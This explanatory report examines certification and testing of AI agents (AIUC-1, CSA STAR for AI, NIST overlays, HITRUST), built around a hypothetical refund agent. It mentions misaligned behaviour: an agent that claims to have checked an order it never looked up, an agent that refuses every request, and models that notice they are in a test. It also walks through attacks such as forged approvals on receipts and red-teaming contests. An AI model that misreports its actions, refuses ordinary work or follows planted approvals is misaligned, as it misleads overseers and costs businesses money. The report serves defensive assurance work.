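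A crosswalk does not show that a company that meets one framework also meets the other. A vendor still needs a separate audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, whatever its AIUC-1 result. The NIST AI RMF is voluntary guidance with no official certificate. The AI Act is law, with its own procedures for establishing compliance, and regulators and courts make the final decision on whether a system complies.

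Optional controls make the problem worse. In the appendix to its FSB response, AIUC matched AIUC-1 to each of the FSB's proposed practices. For human oversight, it listed two optional requirements (C007 and C009), two supplementary human-review controls, D003.4 on human approval, and the logging of an agent's full chain of actions. A vendor can leave out every item on this list, so a certified agent might have none of them, but a hurried reader would conclude that AIUC-1 covers human oversight. AIUC did label the mapping as illustrative and marked most of these items as optional, so the fault would lie with whoever used the table as proof of compliance. The AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment. A recruiter buying a certified hiring agent should ask which controls the vendor selected before relying on the mapping for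 oversight.

### The quarterly revisions

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, according to a website statement quoted in *AIUC-1*. The changes so far look modest. *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, an entry in the software company LatticeFlow AI's catalogue of frameworks, gives 49 controls for the January 2026 version, which appear to be what AIUC calls requirements. The July text has 51 requirements. One addition is A008, on leaked passwords and access keys, since Resilient Cyber's guide to an earlier version counts only seven requirements in the data and privacy domain. In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC also merged its requirement on approval records into E004 and the one on transparency reports into E017.

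Agents change quickly enough to justify updating the standard often. AIUC can add a requirement within months of a new type of attack, whereas the SOC 2 criteria date from 2017. The AICPA's slower process also has advantages, because it gives accountants, vendors and buyers about three months to object to a draft before it takes effect.

Frequent revision makes certificates harder to compare. If one vendor's auditor used the January version and another's used the July version, only the second had to check A008. AIUC advised the FSB that an assurance record should identify the version of the criteria, and buyers should look for it. Vendors also have to keep up with the changes, and anyone who maintains a crosswalk has to recheck it after each release. By comparison, Enterprise AI World reported that the latest MCP policy gives developers at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed.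 AIUC eases the burden by publishing a change history and keeping retired numbers such as E007 in place, so that references in old audit reports still lead to the right entry.

A recent release can also contain outdated references. In the July 2026 release, B001 cites NIST's 2023 classification of attacks as an example of a suitable threat taxonomy. NIST published a new edition in March 2025, which AIUC cites in the sources of the same FSB response. The slip is minor because the classification is only an example, but it remained through several quarterly revisions. Another quarterly release was due in October 2026, so a buyer checking a particular control should consult AIUC's public registry for the current wording.

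## Other ways of extending security standards to agents

AIUC wrote a new standard for agents. Several other organizations have instead extended security catalogues and certificates that vendors already use to cover AI, so a vendor can reuse much of its earlier work. The retailer then has to check how much of the result applies to the refund agent, because an audit may cover a whole company, one product or only a few settings.

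### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance built its AI Controls Matrix on the Cloud Controls Matrix, its older catalogue for cloud services. The latest version of the AI matrix includes the whole cloud catalogue and has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One domain, Model Security, has no counterpart in the cloud catalogue. Its 13 controls address threats such as prompt injection, model tampering, and theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

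The Alliance also assigns duties to each role. In the refund case, the company that trained the underlying model is a model provider, the vendor is an application provider and the retailer is an AI customer. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) includes a step to confirm that the customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits.

A vendor shows buyers how it meets the matrix through STAR for AI, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched in October 2025. At Level 1, the vendor answers 320 questions about its own controls, and the Alliance lists the result in a public registry. No outside auditor checks the answers. A vendor can also submit the answers for an automated review to earn a "Valid-AI-ted" badge, but a review of written answers cannot establish that a control exists or works.

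At Level 2, an independent auditor assesses the controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a vendor can extend an existing ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the AI controls, or widen a SOC 2 examination. The Cloud Security Alliance opened Level 2 in November 2025 and named Microsoft and the customer-service software company Zendesk as the first to achieve it (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

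Level 2 gives the retailer better evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone, because the auditor has to assess specific technical controls as well as the management system. The auditor still mostly examines controls and leaves the testing of behaviour to others. For example, under the matrix's control on input validation, an auditor of an AI customer confirms that the company regularly attacks its own AI application and fixes the weaknesses it finds, but the auditor does not have to attempt an attack.

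The Alliance has also published a crosswalk between its matrix and AIUC-1. Bregkou reports that the version of AIUC-1 from the second quarter of 2026 fully covers 70 of the matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 73 and omits 104. Of those 104, 97 concern subjects such as physical security, human resources and business continuity, which AIUC leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. Bregkou treats the other seven as real additions, including a control against prompt injection. Including that control seems strict, because the July release of AIUC-1 has its own requirements on such attacks.

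The summary ratings in the crosswalk are less reliable than the counts. The Alliance rates AIUC-1's alignment with its matrix as "High" and the EU AI Act's as "Moderate", although AIUC-1 leaves out more of the controls (42%, compared with 34% for the Act). Bregkou explains that AIUC-1's gaps are nearly all intentional, but she says much the same about the Act's. The Alliance also helped to develop AIUC-1, which is another reason for buyers to rely on the counts.

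In March 2026 the Alliance drafted a STAR scheme for agents. By mid-November its programme page still listed only the two general levels, so the retailer cannot yet ask a vendor for an agentic version. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has added AIUC-1 certification to its registry. It is also preparing a catastrophic-risk annex to the matrix. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), the Alliance planned to turn risk scenarios into auditable controls by September 2026, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and publish registry entries in the second half.

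### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must apply and many companies also use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. A company that already follows SP 800-53 can therefore extend its existing programme to AI without learning a new system.

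NIST plans an overview and four overlays, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. Agents come last in the planned order. The only overlay text so far is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued in January for a workshop. The outline's two examples are a model that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants.

The outline does show how NIST adapts SP 800-53 to AI. NIST starts with its own classification of attacks on AI and matches the attacks to controls in the catalogue. It assumes that the organization already has the controls in the catalogue's baseline for systems of moderate importance, and then tailors the selected controls to AI. For vulnerability scanning, SP 800-53 lets each organization set the frequency. NIST proposes scans when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals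 based on risk. It also warns that a minor adjustment to the configuration could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The same warning applies to editing the refund agent's instructions.

Other advice in the outline would be harder to carry over. NIST suggests checking incoming data for unauthorized commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. This may work for sensor readings, which have a fixed format, but not for a forged approval written in ordinary English.

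The timetable has slipped. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 but still listed nothing newer than the January outline. It described the work on agents as two proposed use cases, one for a single agent and one for several agents working together. NIST intends to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

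The overlays project's name changed from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so buyers may need to search for both names.

The Cyber AI Profile, or IR 8596, is broader. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. NIST took comments until 30 January and held three working sessions on it in April and May. In mid-November the renamed project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST had not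 yet released the first full public draft. The profile should help the retailer's security staff set priorities across the company, but it is too general to test a single agent.

CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, has worked on agents more directly. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing them, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative encourages industry-led standards and open protocols and supports research on agents' security and identity, but it offers no certification for vendors.

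The same is true of the overlays, which NIST describes as a voluntary starting point. A large buyer could still write a finished overlay into its contracts and hire an assessor to check that vendors follow it.

### HITRUST's scored assessment

HITRUST, an American company whose security certificates are most common in health care, adds AI requirements to its ordinary assessment. A HITRUST-approved outside assessor examines a defined set of the vendor's systems, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate.

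The assessor scores each requirement by how mature the vendor's practice is, which gives more information than a pass or fail. Under a draft HITRUST requirement on AI access rights, the assessor looks for a policy that covers each element. At the most mature level, the assessor also looks for a process for handling problems and checks how often the organization has used it. The draft applies to AI agents and the skills and plugins they use, while the ordinary security assessment covers the rest of the AI application. A hospital that already demands HITRUST certificates could therefore get some assurance about agents from a familiar document.

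### Least-privilege access when the user is an agent

The HITRUST draft concerns least privilege, the rule that each user should have only the access their work requires. Every serious security catalogue includes this rule, so it is useful for comparing them.

Suppose the vendor's refund agent logs in through an account it shares with the older help-desk software. The account can read every customer's orders, change delivery addresses, issue refunds and create gift cards. The agent only needs to read orders and issue refunds.

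In SP 800-53, the rule is control AC-6, which limits users, and programs acting for them, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. The agent is such a program, so the control already applies to it, and a careful assessor would object to its access to gift cards. A less careful assessor might compare the account with a job description and could easily approve all four of its powers, because they look much like those of a human customer service clerk.

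The AI Controls Matrix keeps the general rule as IAM-05 and adds IAM-18, which restricts an agent to the tools and plugins "necessary for the activity or use case at hand". This gives an auditor a clear reason to ask for a list of the agent's tools, and the vendor would have to remove the tools for gift cards and address changes. A related control, AIS-11, is a single sentence requiring organizations to establish security boundaries for agents, without specifying what those boundaries are.

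IAM-18 is well worded, but the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing AI customers list steps for it that test other things. The steps cover consent preferences, identity mapping, users' access to activity logs, and anonymization, so an auditor could complete them all without looking at an agent's tools. This is probably an editing mistake. It affects audits of companies like the retailer, and the Alliance has separate guidelines for providers like the vendor. A buyer who sees IAM-18 in a report should still ask how the auditor tested it.

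In its outline, NIST keeps the text of AC-6 and changes only the accompanying discussion. NIST now states that least privilege applies to machines as well as people, and mentions AI agents by name. It advises organizations to consider separate, unshared identities for the automated parts of an AI system, and to limit service accounts to specific data and computing resources. If the vendor followed this advice, the refund agent would have its own account, and the logs would show whether the agent or the help-desk software had issued a refund. The outline does not cover tools, which a predictive model does not normally use, but the overlay for agents will need to.

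Even with its own account and a short list of tools, the agent would have more access than it needs at any one time. A clerk's duties are fairly stable, so a company can grant access once and review it a few times a year. The agent's needs change with every conversation. While helping a customer, it needs to see only that customer's order and be able to refund only what they paid. Permanent permission to read and refund all orders is reasonable for a day's work but far too broad for a single chat, where a forged receipt could lead the agent to misuse the extra access at the retailer's expense.

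A temporary permission would fit least privilege most closely. The vendor's software would create it when a conversation begins, limit it to one customer's orders and cancel it when the conversation ends. An auditor could infer this from any of the three texts, but it isn't explicit in any of them. AIUC-1's controls on tool inputs and transaction caps come closer to describing such a permission, but they too leave the design to the vendor.

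### Reports in which the client sets the tests

A vendor that wants evidence on exactly this point can commission it from an accountant. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the client and the accountant settle the tests in advance. The accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. For the refund agent, the procedures might be these:

1. Read the payment tool's configuration and record the refund cap.
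2. In a test copy of the system, submit 50 refund requests above the cap, each with a forged approval, and record how many the system pays.
3. From each of 20 test accounts, ask for another customer's order and record what the agent discloses.
4. Compare a week of refunds in the payment processor's records with the agent's log, and list any that the log lacks.

The accountant might report a cap of $200, no payments in the 50 attempts, one disclosure in the 20, and two refunds missing from the log. The retailer then has to decide whether that is good enough. It needs someone on staff who can recognize that one disclosure in 20 is alarming, while the missing entries might have an ordinary explanation.

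These reports can be more specific than any certificate, and they can cover a single agent. But the client helps choose the tests, so a vendor that knows its agent handles uploaded files badly can leave files out of the procedures, and the accountant's report will still be accurate. A retailer with enough bargaining power should therefore propose some of the procedures itself. Retailers also cannot easily compare two vendors, since each will have agreed to different tests.

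An accountant can also examine an agent against criteria written for the purpose and give an opinion on it. This is a larger job than an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, because the evidence has to support a conclusion about the agent as a whole rather than just an accurate report of the tests.

### Public and private standards

The main arguments for public standards are openness and legitimacy. More than 6,500 people joined the community that NIST set up to help develop the Cyber AI Profile, and anyone could comment on the draft. NIST does not sell certificates, so it has no financial reason to make them easy to get or to add requirements. A government can also build on NIST's text without steering vendors towards one company's product.

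An open process can still be unbalanced, because large AI and security companies can pay staff to attend workshops and write detailed comments, while a small retailer probably can't. A public body also answers to politicians, as NIST showed when it changed its vocabulary in the middle of a project.

Private publishers can move faster than NIST. AIUC's standard for agents is already in use, while NIST's overlay for agents was still a proposal more than a year after the August 2025 concept paper. Private publishers can also write requirements that are easier to test, such as AIUC-1's quarterly attacks by an outside tester, while NIST writes for every kind of organization and tends to leave such details open. But a longer review might have caught mistakes such as the misplaced audit steps under IAM-18.

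The argument makes little practical difference to a retailer choosing an agent this year, because the audits available for agents all come from private schemes or from accountants. Public standards will matter more once NIST, which sells no audits, finishes its overlay for agents. Buyers can then compare private standards with the overlay and ask AIUC or the Cloud Security Alliance to justify any important differences.

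Until then, the retailer can choose among the existing routes by deciding what it wants to know.

| Route | Starting point in security practice | What it examines | Who checks | What comes out | Question it can answer for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Cloud security questionnaire | An AI service's controls | The vendor | Self-assessment in a public registry | What does the vendor say it does to secure its AI? |
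| STAR for AI Level 2 | ISO certification or SOC 2 | An AI service's controls and the organization behind them | An independent auditor | Certification and a registry entry | Has an outsider checked those controls? |
| NIST overlays (agent volume not yet drafted) | SP 800-53 | An AI system and its surroundings | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Voluntary guidance | Which controls should our contract demand? |
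| Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft) | NIST Cybersecurity Framework | A whole organization | The organization itself | A guide to priorities | Where should our own security staff begin? |
| CAISI agent initiative | Voluntary technical standards | No particular vendor or product | Nobody | Research and support for future standards | What might later standards for agents cover? |
| HITRUST AI certification | HITRUST's security assessment | A defined set of systems | An approved assessor, then HITRUST | A certificate based on scores | How mature are the vendor's AI security practices? |
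| Agreed-upon procedures | Accountants' attestation rules | Whatever the parties choose, including one agent | An accountant | Findings without an opinion | What happened in these particular tests? |

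## How an agent's behaviour is tested

An accountant who follows agreed-upon procedures might try 50 forged approvals on the refund agent. A full technical evaluation runs thousands of attempts of many kinds, mixes them with ordinary customer requests, and gives the vendor a list of failures to fix. AIUC-1 calls for outside tests like these at least quarterly, but the tester designs them and the standard sets no pass mark. Two vendors can therefore both say their agents passed after very different tests.

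### Choosing risks and writing scenarios

The vendor first decides what to submit for testing. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides which product counts as one and which tools and data flows the tester will see. A vendor could submit a version of the refund agent that reads only typed messages, while its customers use one that also opens attachments. The tester would then have no reason to test it with a forged receipt.

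In an AIUC-1 assessment, AIUC next compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps the vendor fill the gaps. Testing starts only after that. The whole process takes most companies four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This order makes sense because there is little point in attacking a payment tool before it has a cap, but it means that the vendor has just prepared the agent for the test.

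The tester then turns the risks in the vendor's taxonomy into scenarios. Schellman (2026) says that AIUC uses thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. Suppose that another company's agent once accepted a picture of a manager's email as approval for a payment. A tester who wants to know whether the refund agent has the same weakness might write this:

1. **Starting state:** the order database shows one delivered order for $60.
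2. **Customer's aim:** a refund of $900.
3. **Material supplied:** a receipt that includes a forged approval.
4. **Permitted actions:** refund up to $60, refuse, or pass the case to a clerk.
5. **Failure:** the agent requests a refund above $60. The failure is worse if the payment system pays it.

A tester can turn one template, such as a refund request, into 30 tests by changing the amount, the product, the language and the customer's manner, so 100 templates give 3,000 tests. Large test counts usually depend on a method like this, because testers can't think of thousands of separate ways a refund can go wrong.

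Past incidents are a good source of test scenarios because they show what has happened to working agents. But they are a biased source because companies seldom publicize their losses, and a new kind of agent has few past incidents. This is another reason to add scenarios based on the retailer's own refund policy.

Scenarios with honest customers also show whether an agent is too strict, because the tester can count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful refunds. Without them, an agent that refused every request would pass the whole test, and the retailer would discover the problem only when customers complained.

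### Setting up the agent and its tools

AIUC advised the FSB that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment has appropriate controls. For example, the refund agent's model might request the $900 refund in two vendors' products, and one payment system might pay it while the other rejects it. The tester therefore needs the whole product, including the agent's instructions, filters, permissions and tools, and should record the version of each.

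The Alliance says that AIUC evaluates performance in production. Testing the live product avoids doubt about whether a copy behaves the same way, but it is impractical to pay out thousands of real refunds. For dangerous actions, testers therefore usually use a copy with an imitation order database and payment system, and another model may play the customer.

A simulated test environment can produce misleading results. If the test payment tool keeps timing out, for example, the agent pays nothing and a careless grader records a pass. Drawing on a joint exercise in which government institutes tested agents, UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools, partly to reduce tool errors and partly because a model may detect that it is in a simulation.

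According to UK AISI, earlier joint exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". France and Korea therefore repeated some of the tests with different models, evaluation prompts and temperatures. Temperature is the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

Singapore AISI (2026) and its Korean counterpart examined whether building their test environments separately would affect their findings. The scenarios concerned sensitive data. For example, an agent had to recognize that a password is sensitive and that an outside audience should not see everything an internal one can. The two institutes agreed on the scoring criteria and on the main features of the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, but each built its own environment. A vendor that hires one testing firm can't make this comparison because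 it gets results from only one environment.

Running each scenario only once is another weakness. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refunds a particular late return in one run out of ten. A single run has a 10% chance of catching the error, ten runs have about a 65% chance, and thirty runs about 96%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* warns that single runs on fixed tests give a misleadingly narrow view. It recommends repeated runs, systematic changes to what users type, and fresh tests at intervals to detect gradual decline. It also suggests creating new versions of a test by renaming data fields, reordering responses and introducing faults. For the refund agent, a tester could rename the field that holds the order total and check whether the agent still reads it correctly.

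A tester limited to 3,000 runs can test 3,000 scenarios once each or 300 scenarios ten times each. Testing more scenarios reveals more kinds of failure, while repeating each scenario gives a better idea of how often each kind happens. Either choice is defensible, but a buyer who sees only "3,000 tests" cannot tell which one the tester made.

### Grading the runs

Grading is easiest when software can check what the agent did. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) shows how to do this for customer-service agents. The researchers started from τ-bench, an existing set of tasks that lists the tool calls an agent should make under the company's policy. To measure security instead of accuracy, they checked whether the agent carried out the actions that the attacker wanted. For the airline tasks, they used an agent with no policy to produce calls that the policy would forbid, and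 these violations became the new test cases.

The researchers also note that an agent can fail even when the attacker doesn't succeed. If a fraudster asks for $900 and the refund agent mistakenly sends $30 to another customer, the agent has made an error but the fraudster has gained nothing. A tester who counts only successful attacks will report a lower failure rate than one who counts every wrong action, so the tester's report should state what counts as a failure.

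Other results need judgment. When the agent refuses a refund, several wordings could be acceptable, so a grader has to decide whether the reply was accurate and fair. NAAIMES (2026), best-practice guidance from an international network of government institutes, says that evaluators often assess open-ended answers against a rubric. The guidance mainly concerns capability tests, but rubrics suit refusals too. A rubric for refund refusals might cover whether the agent stated the policy correctly and told the customer how to appeal.

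Either people or a model can apply a rubric, but a model is far cheaper over thousands of runs. AIUC uses AI to help run and analyse nearly 5,000 tests and leaves the final check to people, according to *AIUC-1*, an article on the Italian news site TecnoAndroid. How much the human check adds depends on which runs people read. If they read only the runs that the model marked as failures, they can remove false alarms but will miss any failure that the model marked as a pass.

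False alarms alone can take up much of the reviewers' time. Suppose that 3 of 3,000 runs are real failures, and that the grading model flags all 3 but also wrongly flags 2% of the good runs. The reviewers then have about 63 flagged runs to read, of which 60 are fine. After a few dozen false alarms, a tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real failure.

Wrong passes are a larger danger, and they happen even where checking looks simple. KernelBench is an automated test of small programs that AI systems write for graphics chips. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that 31% of the programs from the AI company Sakana that KernelBench graded as correct were wrong. This figure covers one company's output on one benchmark, so it cannot be used to estimate grading error for customer-service agents. But a conversation about a refund policy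 is probably harder to grade automatically than a short program.

### Why a record of actions is better evidence than stated reasoning

Suppose the refund agent tells a customer, "I have checked your order and the full amount qualifies", without having looked up the order. A grader who reads only the reply may well pass it, but one who also reads the log of tool calls can see that the lookup is missing.

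A grader who checks only the outcome can also be misled. The agent may refund the correct $60 without confirming that the order belongs to the customer in the chat. The database ends up in the right state, but the same shortcut would let a stranger collect someone else's refund. UK AISI concluded from the joint exercise that assessing an agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it took, is as important as assessing the outcome.

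Many models also produce text that looks like reasoning before they act. An auditor can check the log of tool calls against the payment processor's records, but has no second source for checking the reasoning text. This makes the text weaker evidence than the log, even though it is easy to read and seems to explain everything.

AIUC advised the FSB to rely on records of an agent's actions. It recommended that these records include any documents the agent retrieved, the results of policy checks, and human approvals and overrides. It added that storing the agent's reasoning verbatim can create privacy and legal risks.

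Records of actions also have a weakness, because they often do not show why the agent acted. If the agent refuses the forged receipt, it may have recognized the forgery, or it may have misread $900 as $9,000 and refused because the amount was absurd. The agent's stated reasoning may suggest which explanation is right. The tester can then check by running the scenario again with a clearer receipt and a smaller amount, using the new tool calls as evidence rather than the stated reasoning.

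### Severity, repairs and retests

The tester rates each failure by how much harm it could do. An unauthorized $900 refund might be critical, disclosure of another customer's address high, a $150 refund on a late return medium, and a rude reply low. Each vendor sets its own scale, so two vendors may rate the same failure differently, one as critical and the other as high.

Severity ratings based on a single event can hide the cost of frequent small mistakes. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and wrongly pays $150 in 1% of them, the retailer loses $3,000 a day. A $900 fraud once a month costs far less, even though it is rated more severe. The report should therefore give the number of failures at every level of severity.

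It should also give the acceptance criteria, which the tester and vendor should agree on before the test. For example, they might require that the agent make no unauthorized payments in 3,000 attempts and misstate policy in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. If they set the thresholds after seeing the results, they can choose ones the agent has already met. AIUC's list of suitable evidence also includes test conditions, limitations, and any exceptions with their expiry dates.

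The vendor then repairs what it can. It might move the refund limit from the agent's instructions into the payment software, or only add a sentence telling the agent to ignore approvals on receipts. A sound retest repeats the failed scenario and adds variants the vendor has not seen, because a vendor can block the exact wording that fooled its agent without fixing the weakness. It also repeats the ordinary tasks, because the repair may make the agent reject genuine receipts.

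Publishing only the retest result would make the agent look better to buyers than it is. The first round better shows how the agent handles tricks its vendor did not prepare for, so the retailer should ask to see the results of both rounds.

### What firms publish

The announcements give few of these details. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, said that its products went through more than 2,000 tests for AIUC-1 certification. It called them "technical evaluations" in one part of its press release and "enterprise risk scenarios" in another. The tests covered a suite that includes at least three products, and the company did not publish the number of failures or the pass mark. A count of tests is not enough to support its claim that the certification validates that its agents "operate safely and securely in real-world business environments".

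BlackLine, which sells accounting software, went further and published its result of nearly 3,000 evaluations with no critical findings. This is useful, but it doesn't show how many failures were rated below "critical", or whether the figure comes from the first round of testing or the round after repairs.

AIUC has published averages from more than 60,000 evaluations. Agents hallucinated in 9% of interactions and took wrong tool actions in 8%. These figures can be consistent with BlackLine's, because many hallucinations and wrong tool actions do little harm, and some agents do much better than the average. The retailer should not use the averages to predict, for example, 160 wrong tool actions in its 2,000 daily conversations, because testers choose difficult scenarios and most customers ask simple questions.

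A pilot outside AIUC-1 produced the most specific figures. LRQA, an assurance company, reviewed how the start-up Krew governs its voice agent for loan servicing and debt collection. Separately, the testing company Coval ran more than 5,000 simulated conversations with the agent. It found a 100% pass rate on "compliance-critical" measures and an error rate in the low single digits of basis points (hundredths of a percent). If each conversation counts once, that rate amounts to one or two failures in 5,000. LRQA's limited assurance covered Krew's governance framework but not Coval's figures. In the terms of ISAE 3000, Coval was a measurer, and no practitioner gave an opinion on its measurements.

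### How much a clean result proves

Suppose BlackLine's tests numbered exactly 3,000 and none produced a critical failure. The true critical failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not turn up in 3,000 tries.

If an agent fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests. If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, the agent would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

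If the failure rate were at the 0.1% limit, a retailer with 2,000 similar conversations a day would have about two failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the tester would need 30,000 independent tests without a failure.

Dividing the tests among several products weakens the result for each. If all of UiPath's 2,000 tests had succeeded, the limit for the whole suite would be 0.15%. If those tests were spread evenly over the three products UiPath names, each product would have about 667 tests and a limit of 0.45%.

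The assumption of independence does even more to the answer. Two variants of the forged receipt that differ only in the amount will probably both succeed or both fail, so the second adds little information. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with a formula:

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

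Here *m* is the number of variants for each template, and *r* is the correlation between the results of variants of the same template. A correlation of 0 means the results are independent, and 1 means the variants all pass or fail together. For 100 templates with 30 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 194 independent tests.

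| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | 95% upper limit after no failures | Failures this allows in a million similar interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% | about 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% | about 15,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |

When an agent passes every test, the tester cannot work out how strongly results from the same template are correlated, because there are no failures to show a pattern. The tester has to estimate the correlation from an earlier round in which some tests failed, or make a cautious guess. Reports should therefore give the number of templates as well as the number of tests.

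Grading errors raise the limit too. If the grader misses a random fifth of the failures, the limit for 3,000 independent tests rises only from 0.1% to 0.125%. A grader that never recognizes one kind of failure is a much bigger problem, because running more tests will not reveal those failures. Human reviewers can look for them by rereading a random sample of passes. But if they reread 300 and find no mistakes, they have shown only that fewer than 1% of the passes are wrong. There could still be up to 30 missed failures in 3,000 tests, so a check of that size cannot support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%.

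All these limits apply only to the tester's mix of scenarios. If a tenth of the retailer's customers send photographs and none of the scenarios include one, the calculation doesn't cover those customers. Drawing the ordinary tasks at random from real conversations, with personal details removed, would make the result apply to the retailer's actual traffic. This works less well for attacks, because attackers choose what to send.

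### When someone is trying to make the agent fail

A 0.1% failure rate would be tolerable for many kinds of honest mistake, but it is much less reassuring when a fraudster can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same message helps an attacker less each time, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 1,000 tries. Once a trick works, others can copy it. The vendor can respond by limiting attempts. If it suspends an account after five rejected refund requests, an attacker needs 200 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. An evaluation should therefore include these limits and report how many attempts an attacker could make before the vendor noticed.

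Independent research suggests that persistent attackers can usually make an AI agent break its rules. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) reported on a large public competition in which participants tried to do this. They found attack success rates of nearly 100% across different models and deployment scenarios, and turned the results into a benchmark for other researchers.

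A success rate near 100% is compatible with a low chance of success for any single message, because a public competition attracts many people who keep trying. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to attack. A successful attack on a model may not cause a loss if the payment system has its own limits. Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on the model alone to refuse.

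*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a later contest that gives some idea of how much layered defences help. The security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran the ten-day event, which had 11 challenges, in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took an active part. About 98% of the active participants completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had multi-step defences. Participants did somewhat better at manipulating what a model said (about 82.5%) than at extracting protected data (about 74.6%).

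The drop from 98% to 34% is encouraging, though some participants may have run out of time or interest. It matters more to the retailer that about 74 people still got through the hardest defences in ten days, because a fraudster needs only one method that works. The organizers also wanted the challenges to be solvable, so the percentages do not predict how a commercial agent would fare.

These results and BlackLine's clean record can all be accurate. BlackLine's agents may have strong limits outside the model, or its testers may have used a fixed list of scenarios while the contestants changed their approach after each refusal. Failures below "critical" could also explain part of the difference. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so a buyer should ask how many hours people spent attacking the agent and whether they could adapt their attacks.

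### Automated suites and expert testers

Most of the numbers that vendors advertise come from automated suites. A suite runs the same scenarios every quarter, so the vendor can see whether a new model has made the agent worse, and it provides the number of test runs needed to calculate failure rates. SplxAI, which sells automated testing, claims that manual risk evaluations cost five times as much as automated ones, according to Help Net Security's *SplxAI raises $7 million to provide security for agentic AI* (2025). The claim comes from a funding announcement with no supporting data, but automated testing is surely cheaper.

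Running more variants of the same test templates adds little information when their results are correlated. With 100 templates and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same template, going from 30 variants each to 150 raises the total from 3,000 tests to 15,000, but the effective number of independent tests rises only from 194 to 199. Adding 20 new templates with 30 variants each requires just 600 more tests and raises the effective number to 232. Testers therefore learn more by trying new ideas about how the agent could fail than by repeating old ones, and expert testers are a good source of new ideas.

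An expert can read a refusal, guess which safeguard caused it and try something else. Experts also notice combinations that a list of separate risks would miss, such as a harmless answer about delivery addresses that makes a later refund request more convincing. But their results are harder to turn into a failure rate. Two findings in a week may mean that the agent is secure, that the tester was weak or that a week was too short, and another team might find two different problems. A report on expert testing should therefore state who the testers were, what access they had and how long they worked.

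It makes sense to use both expert attacks and automated tests. Experts attack the agent after it first goes into service and after major changes. The tester turns each weakness the experts find into a template, which the automated suite uses to check every later version.

It also helps if some of the experts come from outside the firm that owns the suite. AIUC itself warned the FSB that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". Under AIUC-1, AIUC runs the technical evaluations for every certified vendor. If its suite has no good scenario for forged receipts, certified refund agents from several vendors could share the same weakness, and a retailer comparing their certificates would not see it.

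## From evidence to certificate

After AIUC has tested the refund agent, an outside auditor must also check the vendor's controls before AIUC decides whether to certify the agent. The certificate lasts a year, during which the vendor may change the agent many times.

### The steps and who takes them

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The vendor and its auditor | A named product and a list of evidence to gather |
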